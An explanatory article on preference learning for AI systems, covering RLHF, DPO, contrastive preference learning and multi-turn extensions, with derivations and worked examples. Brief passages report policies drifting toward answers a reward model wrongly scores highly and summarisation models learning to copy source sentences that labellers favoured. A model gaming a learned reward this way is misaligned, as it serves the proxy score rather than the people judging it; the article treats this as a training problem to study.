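# Contrastive preference learning: direct learning from preferences over sequences of decisions

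## What do RLHF, a single-step problem and a sequential problem mean?

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive preference learning (CPL), a method for training an AI system from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, where each behaviour is a sequence of decisions. CPL belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods in which people convey a goal by judging behaviour instead of writing the goal down as a formula. For many goals, nobody knows the formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled RLHF up to deep neural networks, gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Early work dealt mostly with games and simulated robots, but RLHF is now a standard part of training chatbots.

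### Two comparisons

A user asked two language models who the president of South Africa is. One replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred the longer answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes this example from PRISM, a collection of human judgements on the answers of many language models.

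Suppose someone watches two short clips of a robot arm that is meant to pick up a cup, then says which clip is better. In one, the gripper slowly lines up with the cup, and the clip ends before it touches anything. In the other, the gripper snaps shut at once and knocks the cup sideways. Christiano and colleagues collected judgements like this on simulated robots, using clips that lasted one or two seconds. Viewers could also call the two clips equally good or decline to compare them.

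Both cases use the same vocabulary. A *state* is the situation in which the system must choose, such as the user's question or the positions of the arm and cup. An *action* is what the system does there, such as giving an answer or moving a joint. A *policy*, written π(a|s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s; here it is usually a neural network. A *reward* is a number that measures how good an action is in a state. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and a *segment* is part of one, like the two seconds of film. Nobody observes the reward in either comparison. RLHF usually assumes that the person judges as if using a hidden reward function, and training has to recover the necessary information about that function from the person's choices.

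### One step or many

The standard model of a sequential problem, in which decisions follow one another, is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s,a) and transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes expected total reward. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) defines reinforcement learning as the methods for solving sequential problems of this kind.

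Many versions also include a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains γ as the probability that the process continues at each step. A γ of 0.99 then corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps.

A *contextual bandit*, or single-step problem, is an MDP with a horizon of one. It has a state (the "context"), one action and one reward, and then it ends, so the action doesn't influence a next state. The question about South Africa fits this description well enough, because the model's answer doesn't change what the next user asks. The robot arm doesn't fit, because once the gripper has knocked the cup over, every later decision starts from a worse state.

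Text generation can be treated as either a single-step or a sequential problem. A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a sequential problem: the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. Many RLHF methods instead treat the entire answer as one action. This simplification is harmless for some purposes, but it fits long conversations less well because what the user types next depends on what the model has just written. Hejna and colleagues object to the single-step assumption for this reason, noting that real exchanges with a chatbot run over several steps.

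### Values and advantages

In a sequential problem the immediate reward is a poor guide to whether an action was a good one. Three quantities do better.

- V*(s), the optimal value of a state, is the expected total reward from s onwards under the best policy.
- Q*(s,a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in s and following the best policy from then on. It equals r(s,a) plus the discounted expected value of the next state.
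- A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) is the *optimal advantage*. It measures how good an action is compared with acting optimally.

In this example, the gripper hangs slightly askew over the cup, and rewards are not discounted. The gripper can align itself first, which gives a reward of −1 because it takes a little time. Its only possible action is then to close, which always succeeds and gives a reward of 10. Alternatively, it can grab the cup immediately. This succeeds four times in ten, for an average reward of 4, and the attempt ends whether or not the grab succeeds.

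| Action | Expected immediate reward | Q* | A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| Grab | 4 | 4 | −5 |

V* is 9, the value of the better option. Grabbing has the higher immediate reward, but aligning has the higher advantage. This reversal can't happen in a contextual bandit, because nothing follows the action and Q* therefore equals the reward.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms use an advantage without the star, which compares an action with the average action of the *current* policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) defines it this way. The difference matters because an action can be better than the average action of a bad policy and still be a mistake.

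### From comparisons to a policy, in two stages

To learn from comparisons one needs an assumption about how scores turn into choices. Nearly all of this literature uses the *Bradley–Terry model*. If two items have scores u₁ and u₂, the probability that a person prefers item 1 is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(u₁) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂)) = σ(u₁ − u₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

If two options have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. An option that leads by 1 has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one that leads by 3 has a 95 per cent chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out one justification for the formula, which is that people perceive each score with some random error and pick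 whichever looks higher. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the formula follows exactly.

The model's predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so no number of comparisons can reveal their absolute level. The model also predicts that people almost never err when the difference is large. In practice they sometimes do, if only through inattention, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that a judgement was random.

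The score of an answer to a question is its reward. The score of a clip is usually the sum of the rewards inside it, called its *partial return*. Christiano and colleagues used partial return, and so does *SENIOR*, a 2025 method for choosing which clips to show people. Hejna and colleagues reject it in favour of *regret*, which measures how much worse a clip's decisions are than optimal ones.

Reward-model RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model in two stages. Before those stages, developers of a language model train it to imitate good answers written by people. The result serves as the *reference policy*, π_ref.

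In stage one, developers fit a *reward model*, a network that maps a prompt x and an answer y to a single number r(x,y). For each recorded preference for an answer y⁺ over an answer y⁻, the loss is −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)). The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other. This is ordinary supervised learning, much like training a classifier.

In stage two, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn a high score from the reward model. A common choice is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of the better ones while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. The objective is

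maximise E[r(x,y)] − α KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers that the policy π produces. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. The temperature α sets the size of the penalty for differing from the reference policy.

The policy is penalised for moving away from the reference policy because the reward model has seen only a limited range of answers, mostly ones that the reference policy would produce, and its scores are unreliable outside that range. Without a penalty, the policy tends to drift towards answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty is also strict in one direction, since, as Wang and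 colleagues note, the divergence becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to an answer that the reference policy rules out.

The two stages can run at the same time. Christiano and colleagues trained the policy and the reward model together, asking people to compare new clips from the policy and updating the reward model with their judgements. They found that fresh feedback helped stop the policy from exploiting errors in the learned reward.

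### The best policy when randomness earns a bonus

An older objective in reinforcement learning pays the policy for keeping its options open:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ].

H is the *entropy* of the policy in a state, which is the average of −log π(a|s). It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and about 0.69 if it tosses a fair coin between two. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, wanted policies that learn all the good ways to do a task and not just one. They restate a result with a longer history, that the best policy under this objective has a simple form:

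π*(a|s) = exp(A*(s,a)/α).

V*, Q* and A* mean the same as before, except that the total now includes future entropy bonuses. Better actions get more probability, and a higher α spreads the probability more evenly.

The formula can look wrong at first sight. Put the gripper's advantages of 0 and −5 into it, with α = 5, and out come 1 and 0.37. Those add up to 1.37, and the probabilities of all the actions in a state have to add up to 1, because the policy must do exactly one of them. The catch is that 0 and −5 came from the problem without a bonus. Under the new objective the value of a state is no longer the largest Q*, but

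V*(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q*(s,a)/α).

Q* is still 9 for aligning and 4 for grabbing, since closing the gripper afterwards involves no choice and earns no bonus. V* rises from 9 to 10.57, of which about 7.66 is expected reward and 2.91 is entropy bonus. The advantages become −1.57 and −6.57, and the formula gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Subtracting V* inside the exponential is the same as dividing each action's exponential by their total, so the probabilities sum to 1. With continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, an integral replaces the sum. As α shrinks towards zero, V* falls back to the ordinary maximum of 9. At α = 1 the policy already aligns more than 99 per cent of the time.

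Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) treat the more general case in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*. They replace the entropy bonus with a penalty, at every step, for departing from a reference policy. The solution becomes

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(A*(s,a)/α),

and π_ref(a|s) also enters the sum in V* as a weight on each term. If the reference policy grabs 80 per cent of the time, the best policy at α = 5 aligns only 40 per cent of the time, down from 73. The advantage of aligning is then positive, at 3.52, because the penalty drags V* down to 5.48. A reference policy that chooses evenly among all actions brings back the same policy as the entropy bonus.

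Conventions differ between papers. *From r to Q* includes the reference policy's log-probability in the reward, so its formula has no separate π_ref, but the resulting policy is the same. The temperature is also written as β or τ in much of the literature on language models.

### Direct preference methods

A *direct preference method* fits the policy to comparisons with a supervised loss, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. The formulas above relate the best policy to rewards or advantages, so inverting them expresses the scores in the Bradley–Terry model in terms of the policy's probabilities. The policy then predicts which of two items a person will prefer, and training adjusts it until those predictions fit the recorded choices. The best-known example is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived for the single-step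 problem with a whole answer as the action. CPL applies the same idea to segments of an MDP, with the optimal advantage in place of the reward.

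## Why are direct preference methods usually derived for a single step?

DPO starts from the same objective as stage two of reward-model RLHF, but Rafailov and colleagues solved it with algebra instead of reinforcement learning. Their derivation relies in three places on the problem ending after one action.

### The derivation

Take one prompt x and any reward function r. The policy should maximise

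E[ r(x,y) − α log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ],

where the average runs over answers y sampled from π. Dividing by −α turns this into a quantity to minimise:

E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/α ].

Now define

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/α),

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/α) / Z(x).

π* is a proper probability distribution, because its terms are never negative and dividing by Z(x) makes them sum to 1. Written in terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) doesn't depend on π, so only the divergence can change, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/α) and then rescaled.

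This formula is little use as it stands, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = α log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + α log Z(x).

The impossible sum is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and α log Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels:

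P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = σ( α log( π*(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − α log( π*(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ).

The last step puts a trainable network π_θ in place of the unknown π* and looks for the parameters θ that make the recorded choices most likely. The DPO loss is

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( α log( π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − α log( π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ) ],

averaged over the recorded comparisons. This is the reward-model loss with α log(π_θ/π_ref) where the reward used to be. Computing it takes the probabilities of two recorded answers under two networks, and training never has to sample a new answer.

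An example with three possible answers shows the cancellation. Suppose their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and α = 1. Then Z is 2.79 and the best policy's probabilities are 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18. The logarithms of the ratios to the reference policy are 0.97, −0.03 and −1.03. Each is the true reward minus log Z, which is 1.03, so the logarithms preserve the differences between the rewards but not the rewards themselves.

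Two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every family of such reward functions contains exactly one of the form α log(π/π_ref), provided that the reference policy gives every answer some probability. So writing the reward in terms of a policy loses only differences that don't affect choices under the Bradley–Terry model.

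Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is large when α log(π_θ/π_ref) is higher for the rejected answer and close to zero when it is clearly higher for the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

### Where the single step comes in

The exponent in π* contains the reward r in a single-step problem, but Q* in a sequential one. Rafailov and colleagues note in *From r to Q* that the original DPO derivation relies on Q* being equal to r, as it is in a contextual bandit. In the earlier gripper example, the probabilities at α = 5 are 0.73 for aligning and 0.27 for grabbing, from which DPO would infer that aligning has a reward 5 higher than grabbing. That is the correct gap in Q*, but grabbing has the higher immediate reward by 5.

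Z(x) cancels only when both answers respond to the same prompt. If one answer belongs to prompt x₁ and the other to x₂, the term α log Z(x₁) − α log Z(x₂) stays inside the logistic function, and nobody can compute it. In a single-step problem, α log Z(x) is the optimal value V*(x), so the remaining term measures how much better one starting point was than the other. Chatbot developers can easily meet the same-prompt requirement by sampling two answers to any prompt, but the equivalent is harder for robots because two clips cut from ordinary operation rarely begin in the same state.

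Finally, the derivation lets the policy choose all of y. That is realistic for a single answer, where each token the model writes is added to the text unchanged. Transitions are then deterministic, and *REBEL* (2024), a reinforcement learning method for language and image models, points out that in this case a whole sequence of actions can count as one "arm" of a bandit, although the number of arms grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. In a conversation, a user speaks between the model's replies. If y were the full transcript, π* would give more probability to transcripts that went well, including those that went well because the user happened to be patient. An actual policy controls only the model's replies, so it can't reweight the user's lines.

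Rafailov and colleagues later rederived DPO for text generation one token at a time, where transitions are still deterministic.

### A simplification older than DPO

DPO took its one-step problem from existing practice. Machine translation had used it for years. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) traces the idea to translation systems that learned from sparse, noisy user ratings and treated a full translated sentence as a single action. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) then brought reward learning from comparisons to language models. It covered two stylistic continuation tasks and two summarisation tasks, and in all four a person can judge the finished text by itself. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for good stylistic results. The summarisation models needed 60,000 and learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labellers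 liked the copied sentences, possibly because the labellers relied on simple rules of thumb.

The prompts that developers trained on also suited the single-step simplification. Most requested a single answer, such as a poem or a summary, so scoring one answer at a time lost little. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that, of the prompts users sent to OpenAI's models, 45.6 per cent asked for a piece of text, 12.4 per cent were open questions and only 8.4 per cent were chat.

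Reinforcement learning from a single late score is also technically difficult because of credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions in a sequence caused its result. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the probability of each sampled action according to the reward that followed. If twenty replies lead to one score, that score pushes the probabilities of all twenty in the same direction, even if only one of them helped. The other nineteen adjustments are noise, as is the effect of whatever the user happened to say, and averaging out the noise takes many samples. According to Hejna and colleagues, RLHF for language models settled on one reward per query because this reduces the need for credit assignment over long stretches and, with it, the variance of the policy gradient. The learner also doesn't have to explore how its environment behaves, which *A Survey of Reinforcement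 Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the main appeal of the bandit view.

The same survey notes that scoring an entire answer at once has a drawback, because the score gives no guidance about the answer's parts. In control problems, a clip's score is the sum of the rewards for its steps, so fitting the reward model also assigns credit to individual steps. Steps that appear often in preferred clips get high rewards, and the policy then gets useful feedback throughout.

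In practice, RLHF for language models combines the single-step and token-by-token views. The reward model scores a finished answer, as in a bandit, while PPO works token by token. It adds the score at the final, end-of-text token, gives earlier tokens only the penalty for leaving the reference policy, and trains a second network to predict the outcome from a partial answer. Rafailov and colleagues call this an "interesting contradiction". The mismatch is more in method than in aim, because without discounting (a discount factor of 1) the token rewards add up to the score of the answer minus the penalty, so both views have the same best policy. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that practically all RLHF code sets the discount factor to 1 because the score applies to the whole answer.

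Some researchers concluded that treating each token as a separate action was unnecessary. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that if the only meaningful reward arrives at the end and transitions are deterministic, the problem reduces to a prompt, one action and a terminal state, so simpler algorithms that treat the whole answer as one action should be enough. RLOO and GRPO, two widely used alternatives to PPO, usually do this by computing one advantage for the answer and applying it to every token. DPO went further and dropped the sequential view entirely.

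### Learning from preferences began with trajectories

The single-step assumption came after the early work on learning from preferences, which was about robots and control. A single action means little in those settings, so people compared behaviour over time.

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train swarm robots, which are hard to simulate accurately. In each round of their method, the robot demonstrates a policy and an expert ranks the demonstration against earlier ones. An algorithm fits a score to the ranking, and the robot searches for a new policy that combines a high score with behaviour unlike its earlier demonstrations. The score is a weighted sum of the fractions of time the robot spends in each of its sensor and motor states. The expert doesn't need to demonstrate the task or know how to do it. Because each judgement covers a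 full demonstration, the method had to work with only a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings. They tested it on a robot finding its way through a maze and on two robots that had to move in step.

A year later, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* replaced full demonstrations with snippets, usually ten steps long. An expert sees two snippets that begin in the same state and picks the one closer to what an ideal policy would have done. The method keeps a probability distribution over the parameters of that ideal policy and updates it after each answer. It learns no separate reward function and runs no reinforcement learning, so a direct approach to sequences existed eleven years before DPO. But it was far from practical, because each update needed a simulator and a slow sampling procedure, the policies were simple functions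 of hand-picked features, and the "expert" in all four benchmark tasks was a program that answered according to the model's own assumptions. Christiano and colleagues thought it unclear whether the approach would extend to complex tasks or work with real people.

Christiano and colleagues kept the short clips but dropped the shared starting state, because they couldn't reset their simulated robots to arbitrary positions. They admit that this makes the comparisons harder to interpret. It also breaks the condition under which Z(x) cancels, but their method has no Z(x) because it trains a separate reward model. Short clips let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work on whole trajectories, while using less than ten times the human time. People judged a clip nearly as fast as a single still state, and the reward model learned considerably more from the clips.

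So the single step came in with language models, at a time when their typical task was to produce one text on request.

### What the single step costs

To see what can go wrong, suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a jacket without saying that it is wool. The assistant can answer at once, assuming cotton, or ask what the jacket is made of. If it answers at once, the user objects, the assistant corrects itself, and the user gets usable advice after some confusion, an outcome worth 5. If it asks, the user says "wool" and gets the right method straight away, an outcome worth 8.

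The raters see only the first reply. They judge the immediate answer as if it were worth 6, because it looks complete, and the question as if it were worth 3, because it has not helped anyone yet. Under the Bradley–Terry model they prefer the immediate answer 95 per cent of the time. If the reference policy is equally likely to do either and α is 1, DPO trained on these labels produces a policy that answers immediately in 95 per cent of conversations, for an average outcome of 5.1. Labels based on how the conversations ended would have produced a policy that asks the question in 95 per cent of them, for an average of 7.9. Collecting more labels on first replies doesn't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of how good the first reply looks.

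Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why language models so rarely ask clarifying questions. They tested a remedy on short factual questions, many of them ambiguous, and simulated several users who meant different things by each question. If the model asked for clarification, each simulated user replied, the model answered, and the label depended on whether that answer was the one the user wanted. When asking first and answering immediately did equally well, the label favoured the immediate answer, to discourage needless questions. With three base models of seven or eight billion parameters, training on these labels improved the match between the models' answers and those the users wanted by 4 to 5 per cent compared with ordinary labels. The models also became about 3 per cent more accurate at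 judging when a clarifying question was necessary.

Here only the labels take later turns into account, so training can still treat the first reply as a single action. This works as long as someone can play out the rest of the conversation and the model still behaves in later turns as it did when the labels were made.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) argues that judging turns one by one is short-sighted, because the worth of a reply can change drastically with what comes after it. For example, a seller's opening price may look absurd and still be part of a good strategy. The paper models a conversation as an MDP with H steps, in which the state is the dialogue so far, the action is a complete reply, and the next state includes whatever the other party says. Single-turn RLHF is the special case H = 1. Feedback compares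 only the final states of two conversations that began from the same context.

They also don't use the Bradley–Terry model. They look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. Their algorithm, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), reaches it by playing the policy against itself. Instead of expected reward, its version of Q is the probability that a conversation continuing from this reply will be preferred to one from the opponent, minus the penalties for departing from the reference policy. They prove that MTPO converges, with a bound on the remaining divergence that is inversely proportional to the number of iterations.

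In the main experiment, one small language model played a teacher and another played a student with a hidden preference, such as for discussion or hands-on activities. Google's Gemini Ultra model wrote the original dialogues and supplied the preferences. For comparison, Lang and colleagues trained a single-turn version in which Gemini chose whichever of two candidate replies was likely to lead to a better lesson. This is a stronger baseline than one using raters like those in the jacket example, because Gemini was explicitly instructed to think ahead. The table gives the share of lessons that Gemini preferred to those of the single-turn version.

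| Teacher | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 21% | 30% |
| Reward-model RLHF on whole conversations | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO, best variant | 72% | 93–95% |

The last row gives a range because the paper's two entries for that pair don't add up to 100 per cent. Feedback on single turns was still much better than none, as the first row shows.

Another baseline played both candidate replies out to the end of the conversation before Gemini compared them, much as Zhang and colleagues did. Whole-conversation RLHF still beat it 59 to 41, with a smaller model, Flan-T5, as the judge, even though playing the replies out should have removed the guesswork. Lang and colleagues suggest that such labels become outdated because training changes the policy that produced the conversations. This margin is less certain than those in the table, as results varied by about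 five percentage points between training runs.

They also tested MTPO on a car-selling task with a known reward, the sale price. MTPO, trained only on which of two negotiations was better, scored 57.1, while ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the prices scored 58.4. Comparing whole conversations therefore lost very little information in this task.

Lang and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. The models were small even for 2024, and no human took part as student or judge. All their methods used reinforcement learning, with feedback from either a reward model or a preference model. The results support comparing whole conversations, but they don't show whether a loss like DPO's can learn from such comparisons without reinforcement learning or a separate feedback model.

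## When does DPO carry over to sequences, and what stops it?

Whether a loss like DPO's can be used to learn from whole sequences depends on how a sequence's total reward relates to the probabilities the best policy gives to the actions in that sequence. In a single-step problem, the two differ only by α log Z(x), which cancels, but in a sequence they differ by additional terms.

### The sum of rewards, written in terms of the policy

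Take a sequence of T steps, from state s₀ to state s_T, without discounting, and let the policy pay the penalty for departing from the reference policy at every step. Two relations from earlier hold at each step:

α log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s),

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V*(s′)].

The average in the second line runs over the states that could follow. Combining the two gives the reward of step t:

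r(sₜ,aₜ) = α log( π*(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ) + V*(sₜ) − E[V*(s′)].

A recorded sequence contains only the state that actually followed, sₜ₊₁, so add and subtract its value:

r(sₜ,aₜ) = α log( π*(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ) + [ V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₊₁) ] + [ V*(sₜ₊₁) − E[V*(s′)] ].

Now sum over all the steps. In the first pair of square brackets, each state's value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, except at the two ends. What remains is

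Σ r(sₜ,aₜ) = Σ α log( π*(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ) + V*(s₀) − V*(s_T) + Σ [ V*(sₜ₊₁) − E[V*(s′)] ].

The last sum is the luck term. It is positive when chance led to better states than expected from the actions, and it averages zero for any given actions.

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) derives the same split for ordinary discounted returns with no reference policy. In its example, two people pick lottery numbers and one wins. Both choices had the same expected reward, so the win came from the draw, not the choice. The paper treats nature as a second player whose moves select the next state, and the luck term is the advantage of those moves.

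The Bradley–Terry model subtracts one sequence's total from the other's, so DPO's formula is correct for sequences if the three extra terms cancel in that subtraction.

| Extra term | Drops out when | Stays when, for example |
|---|---|---|
| V*(s₀) | both sequences start in the same state | two robot clips begin in different positions |
| V*(s_T) | both sequences reach a terminal state, whose value is zero | a clip stops in the middle of a task |
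| Luck | every action has only one possible next state | a user decides what to reply |

The earlier gripper example shows why the clip's final state matters. If we ignore the penalty and end the clip just after the gripper aligns itself, the reward inside the clip is −1. The starting state is worth 9, the final state is worth 10 and the advantage of aligning is 0, so the identity becomes −1 = 0 + 9 − 10. Aligning was optimal, but the clip's reward is negative because the positive reward comes after the clip ends.

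### What chance does to the comparison

Suppose a delivery robot has only one available action in every state. A door halfway along its route is open half the time. The robot receives a reward of 2 if the door is open and 0 if it is shut. Someone compares a run where the door was open with one where it was shut.

The Bradley–Terry model applied to the returns gives the first run a σ(2) = 0.88 chance of being preferred. But π* and π_ref both give every forced action a probability of 1, so all the log-ratios are zero, and the formula that uses only policy probabilities gives σ(0) = 0.5. The identity explains this gap, since the start is worth 1 and luck adds 1 in one run and subtracts 1 in the other. Training can't close the gap, because the formula gives 0.5 for every possible policy for this robot.

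The error is harmless here because the robot has nothing to decide, but it matters when the robot can choose between two routes. Suppose route A always earns 1, while route B earns 10 one time in five and otherwise nothing, for an average of 2. A run of A is preferred to a run of B with probability of about 0.8 × 0.73, or 58 per cent, since A is almost never preferred when B earns 10. If α is 1 and the reference policy is equally likely to take either route, DPO learns to take A 58 per cent of the time, whereas the best policy at that temperature takes B 73 per cent of the time. The luck term averages zero, but its effect on preferences does not, because the logistic function is nonlinear.

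By the same arithmetic, a route can win most comparisons despite rare, large losses. A route that earns 2 four times in five and otherwise loses 10 averages −0.4, yet it also beats route A in 58 per cent of comparisons.

A reward model can avoid this mistake if the recording shows the gamble's outcome. It can assign the reward of 10, or the loss, to the state where it occurs, and the reinforcement learning stage then weights it by how often that state occurs. DPO can only adjust action probabilities, so it has to attribute whatever happened afterwards to the choice of route.

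Adding the luck term to the loss would fix the formula, but this requires an estimate of V* and a model of the transitions. To estimate luck in their own method, Pan and Schölkopf had to train an extra network to represent transitions, because the probabilities are usually unknown and there are too many possible next states to sum over. A direct method with both additions would lose much of its simplicity.

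### Text generation meets all three conditions

Two answers to the same prompt start in the same state. Both finish with an end-of-text token, after which there is no further reward. And appending a token to a text has exactly one result. All three extra terms therefore disappear, which leaves

P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = σ( Σ α log( π*(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺) / π_ref(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺) ) − Σ α log( π*(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻) / π_ref(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻) ) ).

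The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each sum equals α log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for the complete answer, which is the original DPO formula. Rafailov and colleagues derived it this way in *From r to Q*. Developers don't have to change the loss, because a policy trained with ordinary DPO also solves the token-by-token problem.

The policy itself can be random, because the condition concerns only what happens after it acts. Rafailov and colleagues use this to extend their results to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many steps. Each action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the transition makes that image the new state. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that DPO-style methods also apply in robotics where transitions are deterministic. A real gripper sometimes slips, so the condition holds only approximately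 for physical robots.

The derivation fails when a user or a search engine adds text between the model's actions. M-DPO, a multi-turn version of DPO covered in a later section, has to handle this case.

### Any per-token reward, up to equivalence

*From r to Q* proves two results about what a DPO-trained model represents. One is that, in text generation, reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. Suppose two different reward functions had the same Q*. There must be a last token at which they differ. All later rewards agree, so the next state has the same value under both, and the difference in reward has to appear in Q*, which contradicts the assumption. In the other direction, Q* determines the reward, which equals Q* minus the value of the next state. The proof relies on a text never returning to an earlier state, since every token makes it longer, so it doesn't cover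 MDPs in general.

It follows that any language model is optimal for some reward function, with its logits (the raw scores for possible next tokens) serving as Q*. This is true even of an untrained network that produces gibberish, so the comparisons are needed to find a reward that people would endorse. A policy also doesn't identify a single reward, because adding the same number to all the logits in a state changes Q* and the reward but not the probabilities.

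The other result is that DPO's restricted form of reward, α log(π/π_ref), loses nothing that matters. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions r and r′ equivalent if

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ of the state. Φ shifts reward between steps. Over a whole sequence the shifts add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which is the same for two answers to one prompt if Φ is zero at the end. Equivalent rewards therefore predict the same preferences, and an older theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell shows that they also have the same optimal policy. With deterministic transitions, α log(π*/π_ref) is r(s,a) + V*(s′) − V*(s), so it is equivalent to the true reward with V* in the role of Φ. Every family of equivalent per-token rewards contains a member of this form. The single-step version of the theorem, in the original DPO paper, covered only rewards for complete answers.

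Suppose a user asks for the largest planet, and the reference policy answers "Jupiter" or "Saturn" with equal probability and then ends the text. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and arrives only with the end-of-text token. If α is 1, the value of the prompt is log(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.62. The best policy writes "Jupiter" 73 per cent of the time, and the log-ratios are 0.38 for "Jupiter", −0.62 for "Saturn" and 0 for the end-of-text token. The shifted reward therefore falls on the word that decides whether the answer is right, and DPO learns this credit assignment from judgements of complete answers.

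With unlimited data, DPO would find these numbers. If it learned the right probability for every possible answer, it would also have the right probability for each token, because the chance of starting with "Jupiter" is the total probability of all the answers that start with it. Real datasets usually have only two answers per prompt. For those two, the loss depends only on two sums, and a gap of 1 between them can come from a single token or from a hundred tokens contributing 0.01 each. Which of these the network learns depends on how it generalises from other prompts. Rafailov and colleagues likewise say that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to that of the true reward.

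### Edited summaries and beam search

Their evidence that DPO assigns credit sensibly is thin. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They then planted errors in correct summaries and coloured each token according to its log-ratio. One post was about a job offer with a salary of $38,000. The edited summary changed the offer to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. The log-ratios changed at both errors and little elsewhere. In two more examples, the log-ratios changed at "busted knee" in a summary of a runner's post about shin splints, and at "iPhone" in one about video cameras.

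Three examples can show that something is possible but not how often it happens. The planted errors also contradict the posts, whereas a typical rejected answer is a bit vague, too long, or wrong at one step. Rafailov and colleagues describe the test as qualitative and call for a larger study.

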